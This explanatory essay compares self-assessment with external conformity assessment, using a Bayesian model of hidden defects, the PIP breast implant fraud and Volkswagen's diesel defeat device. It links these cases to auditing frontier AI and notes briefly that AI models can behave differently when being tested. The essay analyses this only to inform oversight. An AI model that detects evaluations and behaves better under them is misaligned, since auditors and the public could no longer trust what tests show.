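# Self-assessment and external assessment when the developer knows more than the evaluator

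## How products are assessed, and what a pass is worth

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Examples include a factory testing its own kettles, a government agency approving a new car model, and a private firm certifying cycle helmets. The CE mark on an appliance is the part of this process that buyers in Europe see.

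Self-assessment is done by the product's developer or maker, and external assessment by an outside body, which may be a private auditor, a non-profit evaluator or a government agency. Standards Portal, a reference site on standards, defines the trade's terms for the parties: the first party is usually the supplier, the second is usually the customer, and the third is a person or body independent of both.

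Under both arrangements, the developer nearly always knows more about the product than anyone outside does, which economists call an information asymmetry. The developer can use this extra knowledge to assess the product better than any outsider could, or to get a bad product through assessment.

AI developers are now in this position too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Those older fields are useful to study because some of their assessments are now known to have passed things that should have failed.

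### From requirement to surveillance

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the process as a chain that starts with a requirement, usually written into a standard. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. A design standard for the same pipe specifies the metal, gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave the maker free to find a better pipe.

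The value of a pass is limited by the requirement the product was assessed against. In the primer's example, someone wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord. A pot can meet that standard and still have a dangerous heating element.

The next step is to gather evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Testing measures some characteristic by a set method. Inspection is an examination of a product or installation. It often relies on a good deal of professional judgement, and it generally supports a conclusion only about the items inspected or the lot they came from. An audit is a systematic search through records and statements. Somebody still has to review the evidence, decide whether it shows that the product meets the requirement, and sign a statement. The statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker signs it,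 and a certificate if an independent body does.

The party that signs for a product may not be the one that tested it. A maker can base its declaration on tests by an independent laboratory, and a certification programme can use reports from the maker's own laboratory. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask who ran the tests.

The last step is surveillance, the repeat checks that keep the statement valid after the first pass. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, has private bodies certify radio transmitters and requires them to keep obtaining samples from suppliers or the market, test them, and report the results every year. Surveillance can also be much shallower. In 2026 European authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% fell short, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but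 42% listings fall short* (2026). The authorities were checking for details such as the name and contact address of a responsible person in the EU, so a listing for an unsafe cot could still pass.

Accreditation bodies in turn assess laboratories, inspectors and certifiers for competence and impartiality. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant international standard, though staff from similar bodies may also review them. So even a long chain of outside checks has some self-assessment at the top.

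### A kettle, a car and a helmet

Kettles go on sale in the EU by self-certification, so the maker declares that the product complies and no outside body has to check it first. The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014) covers equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current, which includes nearly everything that plugs into a wall. The maker compiles a technical file, carries out the assessment or hires someone to do it, signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking and keeps the papers for ten years. No central EU body issues the mark, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, but national authorities may check the kettle once it is on sale and demand the file. The CE mark on a kettle is therefore the maker's own claim, with legal penalties if it is false.

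Cars in Britain and the EU need type approval, which means an authority must approve a sample before the maker may sell the product. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the steps in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* An independent technical service tests samples. The authority documents the specification and evaluates "conformity of production", the factory's arrangements for making every later car match the sample. It can't issue an approval without those arrangements. The approval covers only the recorded specification, as the agency stresses elsewhere.

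Nobody outside the company tests the particular car a family buys. Under whole-vehicle approval, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for that car, so the buyer relies on the authority to have checked a sample and on the manufacturer to have built the car to match it.

Cycle helmets follow a third route because they count as protective equipment of risk category II, and categories II and III need a notified body, according to Compliance Gate's *Notified Bodies in the European Union*, a commercial guide. A notified body is a private or public organisation designated by an EU state to assess products under EU law. It must be independent, impartial and competent, and the European Commission wants its competence verified at regular intervals. The Commission also describes the work of notified bodies as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest", and lets manufacturers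 choose any body with the right designation. However, the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide, last checked in July 2026, warns that some certifiers issue "voluntary certificates" for products outside their competence, and that these certificates have no legal standing as proof.

Some products can take more than one route. A toy needs a notified body if no harmonised standard (one issued by a recognised European standards body) exists for it, or if the maker chose not to follow the one that does. These routes come from a set of modules that the EU adopted in 2008 as part of its New Legislative Framework. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, count eight modules, lettered A to H, which divide the work in different ways between the maker and an accredited in-house or outside body. The EU's AI Act draws on the same set, with one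 route through the provider's internal control and another through a notified body.

### Who should do the judging

The EU directive that covers kettles contains the best short argument for self-assessment. Legislators reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to assess a product because it knows the design and production process in detail, and they concluded that the manufacturer alone should do the assessment. This is a stronger argument than saying that outside assessors cost too much. The people who designed the kettle know which joint is weak and which supplier is unreliable. The manufacturer already employs them, and they can test on the day a design changes, without waiting for an appointment or explaining the product to an outsider.

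Cost and secrecy can also favor self-assessment. In 2022 NIST advised US agencies to accept software vendors' own statements about their security practices unless a risk assessment called for more. Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) attributes this partly to concerns about expense and intellectual property. The advice is more striking because it responded to an executive order that followed the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a contractor's software.

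Carnahan and Phelps are more guarded about when a maker's own assurance is enough. They write that regulators generally rely on it when the consequences of a defect are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling bad products, or when there is a way to get those products off the market. The last two conditions depend on somebody finding the defect after the sale. That is likely with a kettle that gives people shocks, but less likely when the harm is slow, spread thinly over a whole city, or hard to trace to any one product.

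The argument for an outside assessor is that a maker loses sales if it fails its own product, while a certifier is required to decide free of commercial and financial pressure. For that reason, Carnahan and Phelps say certification "may provide a higher level of confidence". They are right to say "may", because requiring a body to be impartial doesn't guarantee impartiality, and notified bodies work for fees. In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues see two advantages in giving the task to private bodies, savings for the state and access to specialists. They also see one large risk, which is that the bodies formally serve the public interest but have the makers as customers. Their analysis concerned the draft of the AI Act, but the conflict exists wherever the maker chooses and pays its assessor. They conclude that a notified body's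 duties will be about as effective as the penalties for neglecting them.

External assessors also have less information than the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give assessors more access, it is usually under a private contract that lets the developer influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. They propose giving auditors deep access to confidential material and protecting their independence by making them disclose financial ties, stopping developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers.

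The maker knows more about the product than an outside assessor does but has a worse motive, though how much worse depends on who pays the assessor. Regulators often don't rely on either one alone. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing and adds fines, criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls, which suggests that it doesn't expect the tests to catch everything.

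### How a bad product gets through

An honest and competent assessor can pass a bad product for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

Sometimes the maker knows facts that the assessor never sees. Suppose a kettle company sends a sample to a laboratory and a month later switches to a cheaper plastic for the handle. The test report is accurate and the technical file is in order, but both describe the kettle with the old handle. An assessor closes this gap with access to purchase records and internal emails, interviews with staff, and a right to visit the factory.

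In other cases everything the maker shows is true, and the trouble lies in what it has left out. This is selective disclosure. Take a test that catches a defective product nine times in ten. A maker who runs it ten times on the same defective product, with luck independent from run to run, has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to put in the file. Nobody has forged anything. Brundage and colleagues make a similar complaint about published AI evaluations, from which outsiders can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. What the assessor needs is a full count of the tests that the maker ran, or sole control over running them. (A wary reader might also treat silence as bad news, an idea that economists have developed into a theory of disclosure.)

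Some products behave differently when they are being tested. An assessor may have accurate results from every run and still not have measured how the product behaves in ordinary use. Seeing more results or repeating the test under the same conditions doesn't help. The assessor has to either measure the product in use, in a way that neither the product nor its maker can detect, or examine its inner workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Diesel cars are the best-known example, and AI models can now behave this way too.

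Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies, where assurance means justified confidence that a claim is true. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out deception serious enough to matter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

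A bad product can also pass without any deception if the developer doesn't know about the flaw either. A company that has tested its kettles only with soft water won't know what limescale does to the safety switch. It will sign its declaration in good faith, so penalties for lying won't apply. Those penalties may even discourage testing, if a company realises that it can't be guilty of concealing a flaw it never looked for. An outside evaluator may notice what the developer has missed. For example, a laboratory that has broken helmets from forty manufacturers may recognise a weak buckle that its designer has never seen fail.

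### Putting a number on it

How much should a pass reassure anyone, given all that? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer from four quantities:

- *p*, the share of products that are defective before anyone assesses them;
- *s*, the detection rate: how often the assessor fails a defective product when the defect is there to be seen;
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: how often the assessor fails a sound product by mistake;
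- *h*, the probability that a defective product looks sound to the assessor, for any of the reasons above.

The assessor treats a product with a hidden defect exactly like a sound one, and so fails it only by accident, at rate *f*. A product with a visible defect fails at rate *s*. Weighting the two by how common they are gives the effective detection rate:

*q* = *s*(1 − *h*) + *fh*

A defective product then passes with probability 1 − *q*, and a sound one with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that a product which passed is defective is the number of defective passes divided by the number of all passes:

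P(defective given pass) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a crate holds 1,000 products, of which 200 (20%) are defective and 800 are sound. The assessor catches 90% of visible defects and mistakenly fails 10% of sound products. This means 720 sound products pass, however many of the defects are visible.

If nothing is hidden, the assessor catches 180 of the 200 defective products. Of the 740 products that pass, 20 are defective, or 2.7%. Such a pass is worth a lot to a buyer because it cuts the risk of getting a defective product from one in five to about one in 37.

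If 80% of the defects are hidden, 160 of the 200 defective products look sound, and 144 of those pass. The other 40 have visible defects, and 4 of those pass too. That makes 148 bad products among 868 passes, or 17%. The assessor is as skilled and works as hard as before, but a pass now lowers the risk by only three points. If every defect is hidden, 180 bad products pass along with the 720 good ones, so the risk stays at 20% and a pass gives no information about whether a product is defective.

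| Share of defects hidden (*h*) | Defective products that pass | All products that pass | Chance that a passed product is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 740 | 2.7% |
| 40% | 84 | 804 | 10.4% |
| 80% | 148 | 868 | 17% |
| 100% | 180 | 900 | 20% |

A better test does little to reduce the risk. If 80% of defects are hidden, an assessor who catches every visible defect still leaves the risk at 16.7%. Halving the hidden share while keeping the original imperfect test lowers it to 10.4%. On these numbers, an assessor should spend money on getting more access before spending it on better instruments.

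A fail is also less reliable when defects are hidden. The share of failed products that are defective drops from 69% when no defects are hidden to 39% when 80% of defects are hidden, so most makers who complain that the assessor failed a good product are right.

The same arithmetic applies to self-assessment. If a maker from whom nothing is hidden runs the same test but acts on only half of the real defects it finds, its effective detection rate is 45%, and 13% of the products it passes are defective. An outsider does equally badly when about 56% of defects are hidden, and is the better judge only below that share. The threshold depends on how often the maker fails to act on defects it finds, so there is no general answer to who should assess. The formula also covers the maker who reruns the test up to ten times and files a pass. In that case, 130 of the 200 defective products get a pass,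 along with practically all of the sound ones, so 14% of products with a filed pass are defective.

The risk after a pass also depends on how common defects were to begin with. If only 2% of kettles are defective and 80% of defects are hidden, a kettle that passes still has about a 1.7% chance of being defective. The assessment has barely reduced the risk, but most buyers will be fine anyway, which helps to explain how a weak procedure can run for years without anyone minding.

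The formula makes the assessment look better than it is, because it treats all defects as equally bad and equally likely to stay hidden, whereas a maker has the most reason to hide the worst ones. It also assumes that *h* is known, though *h* is the hardest of the four to find out. An assessor can estimate *s* and *f* by running the test on products whose condition is already known. But when a product passes with a hidden defect, the assessor records a success, so evidence about *h* has to come from other sources: accidents, recalls, insiders who talk, or a back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement to see whether the first one reported truthfully. Apart from the back-check, most of this evidence appears only after the product has been on sale for some time.

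## Medical devices: certified breast implants and the record of two approval systems

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991, made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world until March 2010, when French inspectors discovered that most of them contained an unapproved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (FDAnews, 2015). *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (Jeanneaud, 2013) gave a figure of about 300,000. About 30,000 of the women were French, and by 2018 more than 18,000 of those had had their implants surgically removed, as the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that year.

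PIP had an external assessor, its notified body TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), which the French health products agency, Afssaps, compiled from official archives, lists 13 TÜV audits of PIP between October 1996 and January 2010. The first was a trial run before certification, and the other 12 all ended in PIP's favour. The last finished on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before the inspectors found the wrong gel.

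### What TÜV undertook to check

A 1993 EU directive governed medical devices while PIP was in business. It required a notified body, chosen by the maker, for every class of device except the lowest-risk one.

TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It approved the system in October 1997 and renewed that approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design file, which described the product and named the gel. It certified the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009.

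A notified body could do all of this without cutting open an implant. The directive relied on PIP to declare any change of ingredient beforehand. So the system worked well against a maker with a sloppy factory or a badly documented design, but offered little protection against one that kept a correct file and made implants that didn't match it.

Afssaps had stronger powers than TÜV. Its inspectors could choose their own samples, seal them and send them to the agency's laboratories. But in 2009 it had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for a market of nearly two million different medical devices, and it left routine checks to the notified bodies. The directive didn't oblige TÜV to pass on its audit reports, and TÜV didn't, so Afssaps worked without them.

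### An empty order book

The approved gel came from an American supplier, NuSil, as two components that PIP had to mix in a ratio of three to one. Afssaps inspected the factory in June 2001 and found no other gel there, but it found one batch with a ratio of 2.7 to one, which PIP attributed to a weighing error. PIP withdrew the batch, and Afssaps recorded every deviation as resolved. Its inspectors did not return for almost nine years. The agency's laboratory also tested sample implants and got results similar to those for other brands.

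That inspection may well have been accurate. The criminal investigation concluded that PIP started using its own gel in October 2002, more than a year later, though Mas stated in 2010 that he had "always" put it in the smooth and textured models. PIP made this gel from silicone materials that their suppliers did not intend for medical use. An employee told Afssaps that there was no written procedure for making it, and the gel varied from batch to batch. Some models still contained NuSil gel, so nobody could be certain which gel an implant contained without analysing it. The case resembles the earlier example of the kettle with the cheaper handle, except that PIP knew what it was doing. A French court convicted the company's managers of aggravated deception and fraud in 2016.

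PIP could not easily disguise how little of the real gel it was buying. Its purchases from NuSil fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that should have contained NuSil gel that year. These figures appear in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, that drew on the criminal investigation. TÜV had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits from November 2004 to February 2009. Certifiers told the investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit.

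TÜV's lawyers made a serious argument that nobody could spot the shortage by glancing at a list of orders. An auditor would have had to find the orders for this one gel among those for many raw materials, including other NuSil products, then identify the implants that used it, work out how much gel they needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Professional standards called for audits by sampling, and TÜV said that such a reconciliation made sense only if the auditor already had reason for suspicion.

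The comparison is tedious, but there is a case for doing it routinely, because it requires no skill in chemistry and no cooperation from the maker beyond access to its accounts. Existing stock might have explained one year without purchases, but purchases had already been too small for two years. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly.

### How the fraud came to light

Surgeons noticed problems with PIP's silicone implants before any assessor did. Health professionals sent Afssaps 8 reports about the implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, mostly about ruptures. A surgeon in Marseille e-mailed the agency about poor implants in November 2008 and got no answer. In October 2009 the surgeon wrote again, by registered letter, to describe 13 destroyed PIP implants, and Afssaps replied in March 2010.

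The agency was slow partly because its statistics looked fine. It compared brands by dividing the ruptures that health professionals reported by the number of implants sold. At the end of 2009, PIP's rate was 0.107%, lower than the 0.121% of another French manufacturer, Sebbin.

PIP's own reports gave a very different picture. Manufacturers also had to report incidents, and PIP reported several times as many ruptures as the surgeons did:

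| Year | Ruptures reported by health professionals | Ruptures reported by PIP | Cumulative rate, professionals' reports only | Cumulative rate, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5 | 84 | 0.047% | 0.256% |
| 2008 | 21 | 120 | 0.073% | 0.436% |
| 2009 | 29 | 124 | 0.107% | 0.612% |

Afssaps left manufacturer reports out when it compared implant brands. Only two of the seven manufacturers other than PIP reported incidents with their implants, so a brand could look dangerous merely because its maker reported incidents more diligently. Excluding these reports was a reasonable way to make the brands comparable, but it discarded most of the evidence about PIP. The agency attributed the rise in PIP's reports to over-reporting.

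Others had also seen warning signs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter. PIP mentioned neither the inspection nor the letter when it described its position in the United States to Afssaps the following year. Australia's regulator complained to Afssaps in 2001 about PIP's poor answers and suspected a fault in the company's quality system. In May 2006, 28 complainants in Nottingham took legal action over weak implant shells. Afssaps didn't hear of the action at the time and, as far as it could tell, neither did the British health authorities.

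On 26 November 2009, an expert who advised Afssaps passed on an accusation against PIP, with photographs of containers of raw material that had not come from NuSil. One label carried PIP's name. The agency summoned PIP in December and asked where its materials came from. PIP answered in January with documents that named only NuSil gel, and argued that more implants were rupturing because more were being sold. Some of the documents didn't match, so in February the agency decided to inspect the company.

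Afssaps gave PIP five days' notice of the inspection. The division that ran it did not suspect fraud, and its inspector did not receive a photograph of the containers until the day before the visit. He and a colleague discovered the fraud on the second day, 17 March 2010. Afssaps suspended sales of the implants on 29 March, and TÜV withdrew the last of its certificates on 6 April.

Afterwards, the agency's tests showed that the gel irritated tissue but did not establish that it damaged genes. France's National Cancer Institute found no data linking PIP implants to more cancer than other brands. The health ministry still recommended offering removal as a precaution.

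### What a notified body owes to patients

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, so the women looked to TÜV for compensation. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

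Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how far a notified body's duties went. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a maker's business records. But it had to be alert, and if it found evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The judges reasoned that these obligations would have no effect if the body's discretion were unlimited. They also held that notified bodies act to protect the people who ultimately receive the devices, and left national law to decide when those people could sue.

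This rule is somewhat circular. An assessor must look harder once it has evidence of noncompliance, but if the manufacturer is hiding things, the assessor may get that evidence only by looking harder. The problem looked especially bad in the case before the EU court. According to the German file, TÜV had made eight visits from 1998 to 2008, all of them announced, and had never inspected business records.

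The French courts found a way out, because their criminal file showed that the auditors *had* looked at purchase orders. The evidence that triggered the duty was already in front of them. It took the courts ten years to settle on this:

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable to distributors and hundreds of women.
- In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment and held that TÜV had "respected the obligations incumbent upon it", as Reuters' *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (2015) reported.
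- In 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the acquittal and sent the case to Paris.
- In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found both TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable, and awarded provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 to each successful claimant. It limited their liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of liability.

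The last of these rulings, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), examines the auditors' conduct in the most detail. They had recorded serious and recurring deviations in sterilisation and complaint handling, and had been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in 2006. Yet they played down these problems and recommended keeping the certificate. The French TÜV company had also grown steadily closer to PIP since 1997. It managed PIP's commercial dealings with the German notified body and set that body's fee.

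The Cour de cassation rejected parts of the appeal rulings. The Paris court had held that TÜV did not have to make a surprise visit until September 2006, but had also found that the missing purchases of 2004 were a warning sign. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction. In a parallel case, it objected that the appeal court had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. Further rulings in January and June 2024 again accepted that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by evidence, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

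### Would a surprise visit have worked?

The French authorities disagreed about whether an unannounced inspection would have exposed PIP's fraud. The Paris appeal court had no doubt that one in September 2006 would have uncovered the drums of industrial gel and the orders for it, because PIP took no special care to hide them except during audits. The agency Afssaps, in its executive summary, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, saw no obvious reason to think that even an unexpected inspection would have worked against so elaborate a fraud.

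The court's position is stronger. It had the results of a criminal investigation, whereas Afssaps worked only from archived documents and was explaining its own failure to inspect for almost nine years. But the inspection that caught PIP was announced, so surprise can't have been essential. The inspector in 2010 came because implants had ruptured, and he had a photograph of what he was looking for. TÜV's auditors had neither lead and came to check whether a system was in order. PIP might easily have passed a surprise audit that looked only at procedures, as it had passed thirteen audits before.

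Afssaps' proposals suggest that it partly agreed. It asked for more unannounced inspections, and wanted every inspection to include a comparison of the raw materials bought with the products finished. It also wanted inspectors to look at raw material prices, since a low price may indicate poor quality.

Afssaps had meanwhile inspected the other manufacturers of silicone implants on the French market to check that they were using the materials listed in their files. It sent two of the six formal notices to comply and drafted a health policy decision against a third, which had not told its notified body about major changes. Once the companies had promised corrections, Afssaps judged that the implants could stay on the market. None of these cases was as serious as PIP's, but three of the six manufacturers had departed from what their assessors believed they had certified.

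European rules changed in the same direction. The directive had always allowed notified bodies to make unannounced audits, but they had largely not used this power. In a recommendation on how to conduct these audits (reproduced by Lexaris), the European Commission explained that practical guidance was needed "in the absence of established practice for unannounced audits". The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which the EU adopted in 2017 to replace the directive, requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices. For the highest-risk class, it also provides for checking that the quantities of material bought match the number of devices made.

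PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one such audit would have taken place during it. The check on quantities looks like the more valuable change. A company can keep a few compliant implants ready for an auditor, but to make its accounts balance it would have to buy the expensive gel or forge the purchases.

### How far the American regulator relies on the maker

PIP never got approval to sell its silicone implants in the United States. The FDA restricted silicone gel implants to clinical trials and a few exceptional uses in 1992, and did not allow them back on the general market until November 2006, when it approved implants from two manufacturers that had supplied clinical studies. These restrictions kept PIP's silicone implants away from most American women. They don't show that the FDA would have detected the industrial gel, because the agency was assessing the safety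 of silicone implants in general.

In the United States, the FDA, a government agency, makes the decision that a notified body makes in Europe, but the evidence still comes largely from the manufacturer. The FDA generally uses its stricter route, premarket approval, for the riskiest and most novel devices, and the manufacturer submits data on safety and effectiveness. *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary on device registries, describes the requirements for this data as flexible and its quality as uneven. It adds that only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials, and that many studies measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about.

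Under the other main route, 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called for abolishing this route because the process could not assure that devices were safe and effective.

A government assessor has an advantage over a notified body because it has no customer to lose, but it faces much the same information problem. If a maker ran an honest trial and later changed the material, it would have an accurate file with the FDA, just as PIP had with its notified body in Cologne. The FDA would depend on inspections and injury reports to discover the change.

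European approval has usually come sooner. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined ten kinds of heart and blood-vessel treatment that used 27 devices newly approved in Europe. The gap between European and American authorisation was three to seven years, and only seven of the devices also had American approval. The researchers wanted to compare the evidence each system had relied on, but they had no access to the clinical data that notified bodies used, so they substituted assessments that Austria had made before deciding whether to pay for the treatments.

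### What recalls and injury reports can show

Counting how many devices later hurt people or are returned to the maker can be a badly misleading way to judge an approval system, as the figures for PIP's silicone implants show. Health professionals in France had reported 78 ruptures by the end of 2009 and 757 by the middle of January 2012, although PIP had sold nothing since March 2010. The reported rupture rate for the same 73,000 implants had risen almost tenfold.

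Some of that increase was real, since the implants were getting older and surgeons found ruptures while removing implants as a precaution. But 109 of the ruptures, more than doctors had reported in the entire previous decade, had happened before the suspension and were reported to Afssaps only afterwards. If public attention can increase reporting this much within one country, a difference in reported harm between Europe and America is weak evidence of which system lets through worse devices, unless people look for harm equally hard in both places.

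*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled surveys of health professionals about harm from medical devices. About 45% had come across such an event, and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures can be compared only roughly, because they come from overlapping but different groups of studies, with large differences between them. Still, it seems that well over half of the professionals who encountered a problem never reported one.

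In the United States, manufacturers do most of the counting of device problems. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use* used the FDA's database of device incidents to study small fasteners that hold a graft in place inside a blood vessel. It explains that manufacturers must report the events they hear about and supply most of the entries, while hospitals and clinics supply about 5%. To work out how common the problems were, the researchers also needed to know how many of the fasteners surgeons had used. No public figure existed, so they asked the manufacturer, which estimated about 7,000. Anyone who calculates a failure rate this way relies on the company under assessment for most of the incident reports and for the number of devices used.

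Even within one country, the counts can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. The 2012 systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* describes Heneghan and colleagues' analysis of British warnings. Safety notices from manufacturers rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. The manufacturers had probably changed how they reported, since a twelvefold increase in danger would almost certainly have raised the number of regulator alerts too.

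Timing also makes the two systems hard to compare. Suppose a device goes on sale in Europe five years before it reaches America. By then its maker has seen how it fails in European patients and may have fixed it. Makers whose devices did badly in Europe may never apply for American approval. The devices that American patients get will therefore look safer even if the FDA's reviewers add nothing. The device has also had five more years in Europe in which it could be recalled. A fair comparison has to follow similar devices for equal periods, and even then it can't fully separate the effect of a stricter assessor from the advantage of going second.

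Comparing the two American routes is not much easier, even though they share a regulator and reporting rules. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports that some studies found fewer recalls among devices that went through premarket approval than among those cleared because they resembled an older product, while others found more. Riskier devices go through the stricter route, so a higher recall rate there may reflect the devices rather than the review. The scoping review found very little evidence on European approval, because the data are not public.

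Devices that makers certify themselves ought to offer the cleanest test of self-assessment. In the EU, makers can generally certify devices in the lowest-risk class without a notified body. Of the 447 alerts that the British regulator issued from 2006 to 2010, 132 (30%) concerned low-risk devices and 60 (13%) high-risk ones. Low-risk devices can therefore cause problems serious enough for a national warning. But we can't conclude from these counts that self-assessment works worse than external assessment, because there may be far more low-risk devices, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many of each were in use.

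Heneghan and colleagues had contact details for the manufacturers of 192 recalled or withdrawn devices. They asked these manufacturers which body had approved each device, what clinical data had supported the approval, and what had gone wrong. Four manufacturers provided the information.

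## Volkswagen's diesel cars: a product built to recognise its test

In September 2015 the German carmaker Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) low during official tests and let them rise on the road. US law calls such software a defeat device. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had it, according to the European Court of Auditors' briefing paper *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Nitrogen oxides are gases that form when fuel burns and that harm people's health.

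Car regulators had a stronger system than the one that certified PIP's implants, because somebody measured the exhaust of a sample car before a model went on sale. The measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to cars in everyday driving.

### How a diesel car got its certificate

To sell cars in the United States, a carmaker needed a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each group of similar vehicles in each model year. The carmaker tested the car and sent the EPA the results. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) ran a parallel process for its state, with limits at least as strict.

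In the main test, a driver followed a fixed 31-minute pattern of speeds that imitated city traffic. The car stayed in place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn. *How They Did It*, a technical study of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the speeds and other conditions were public so that an independent party could run the test openly and fairly. Additional tests covered aggressive driving, and hot weather with the air conditioning on. Later checks on cars that had done at least 50,000 miles also used a dynamometer.

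The maker also had to describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part or program that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. A device that weakened the controls in normal driving counted as a defeat device unless an exemption applied, for example because the engine needed it to avoid damage. The EPA would not certify a car with a defeat device, but it relied on the maker to list every auxiliary device honestly.

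Europe relied on type approval, in which a technical service tested a prototype, sometimes on the carmaker's premises and usually at the carmaker's expense. One country's approval was valid across the EU. Defeat devices had been illegal there since 2007, but nobody seems to have looked for them. The campaign group Transport & Environment followed the European Parliament's hearings with the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities. Its report *See, hear, speak no evil* states that none of the four had checked how cars performed outside the official test.

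### One engine, two ways of running it

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market, where a much stricter NOx limit was about to apply. Their supervisors realised that they couldn't build an engine that would both meet the limit and attract enough American buyers. Volkswagen accepted these facts as true in its 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice.

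The engineers had several ways to reduce NOx, each with a drawback. Feeding exhaust back into the engine makes more soot, which fills the filter faster. A NOx trap needs regular cleaning with extra fuel. Injecting urea works better, but the tank needs refilling. For the larger 3.0-litre engine, staff at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cut the dose of urea outside tests. That allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

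The software inferred from driving conditions, such as the time since the start and the distance covered, whether the car might be on a dynamometer. If so, it kept emissions low; otherwise it relaxed the emissions controls, and NOx could rise to 35 times the American limit.

Contag and colleagues point out that such software doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it errs only by mistaking ordinary driving for a test. It can treat the car as being under test until something rules that out. The maker might lose its certificate if the software missed a test and the car ran dirty on the dynamometer, but running clean on an ordinary road carries no such risk.

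General Motors had used the same principle in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. When a driver switched on the air conditioning, which was off during official tests, the engine changed to a fuel mixture that fixed a stalling problem but produced too much carbon monoxide. The company paid an $11 million fine. American regulators therefore knew ten years before Volkswagen started that a carmaker might do this.

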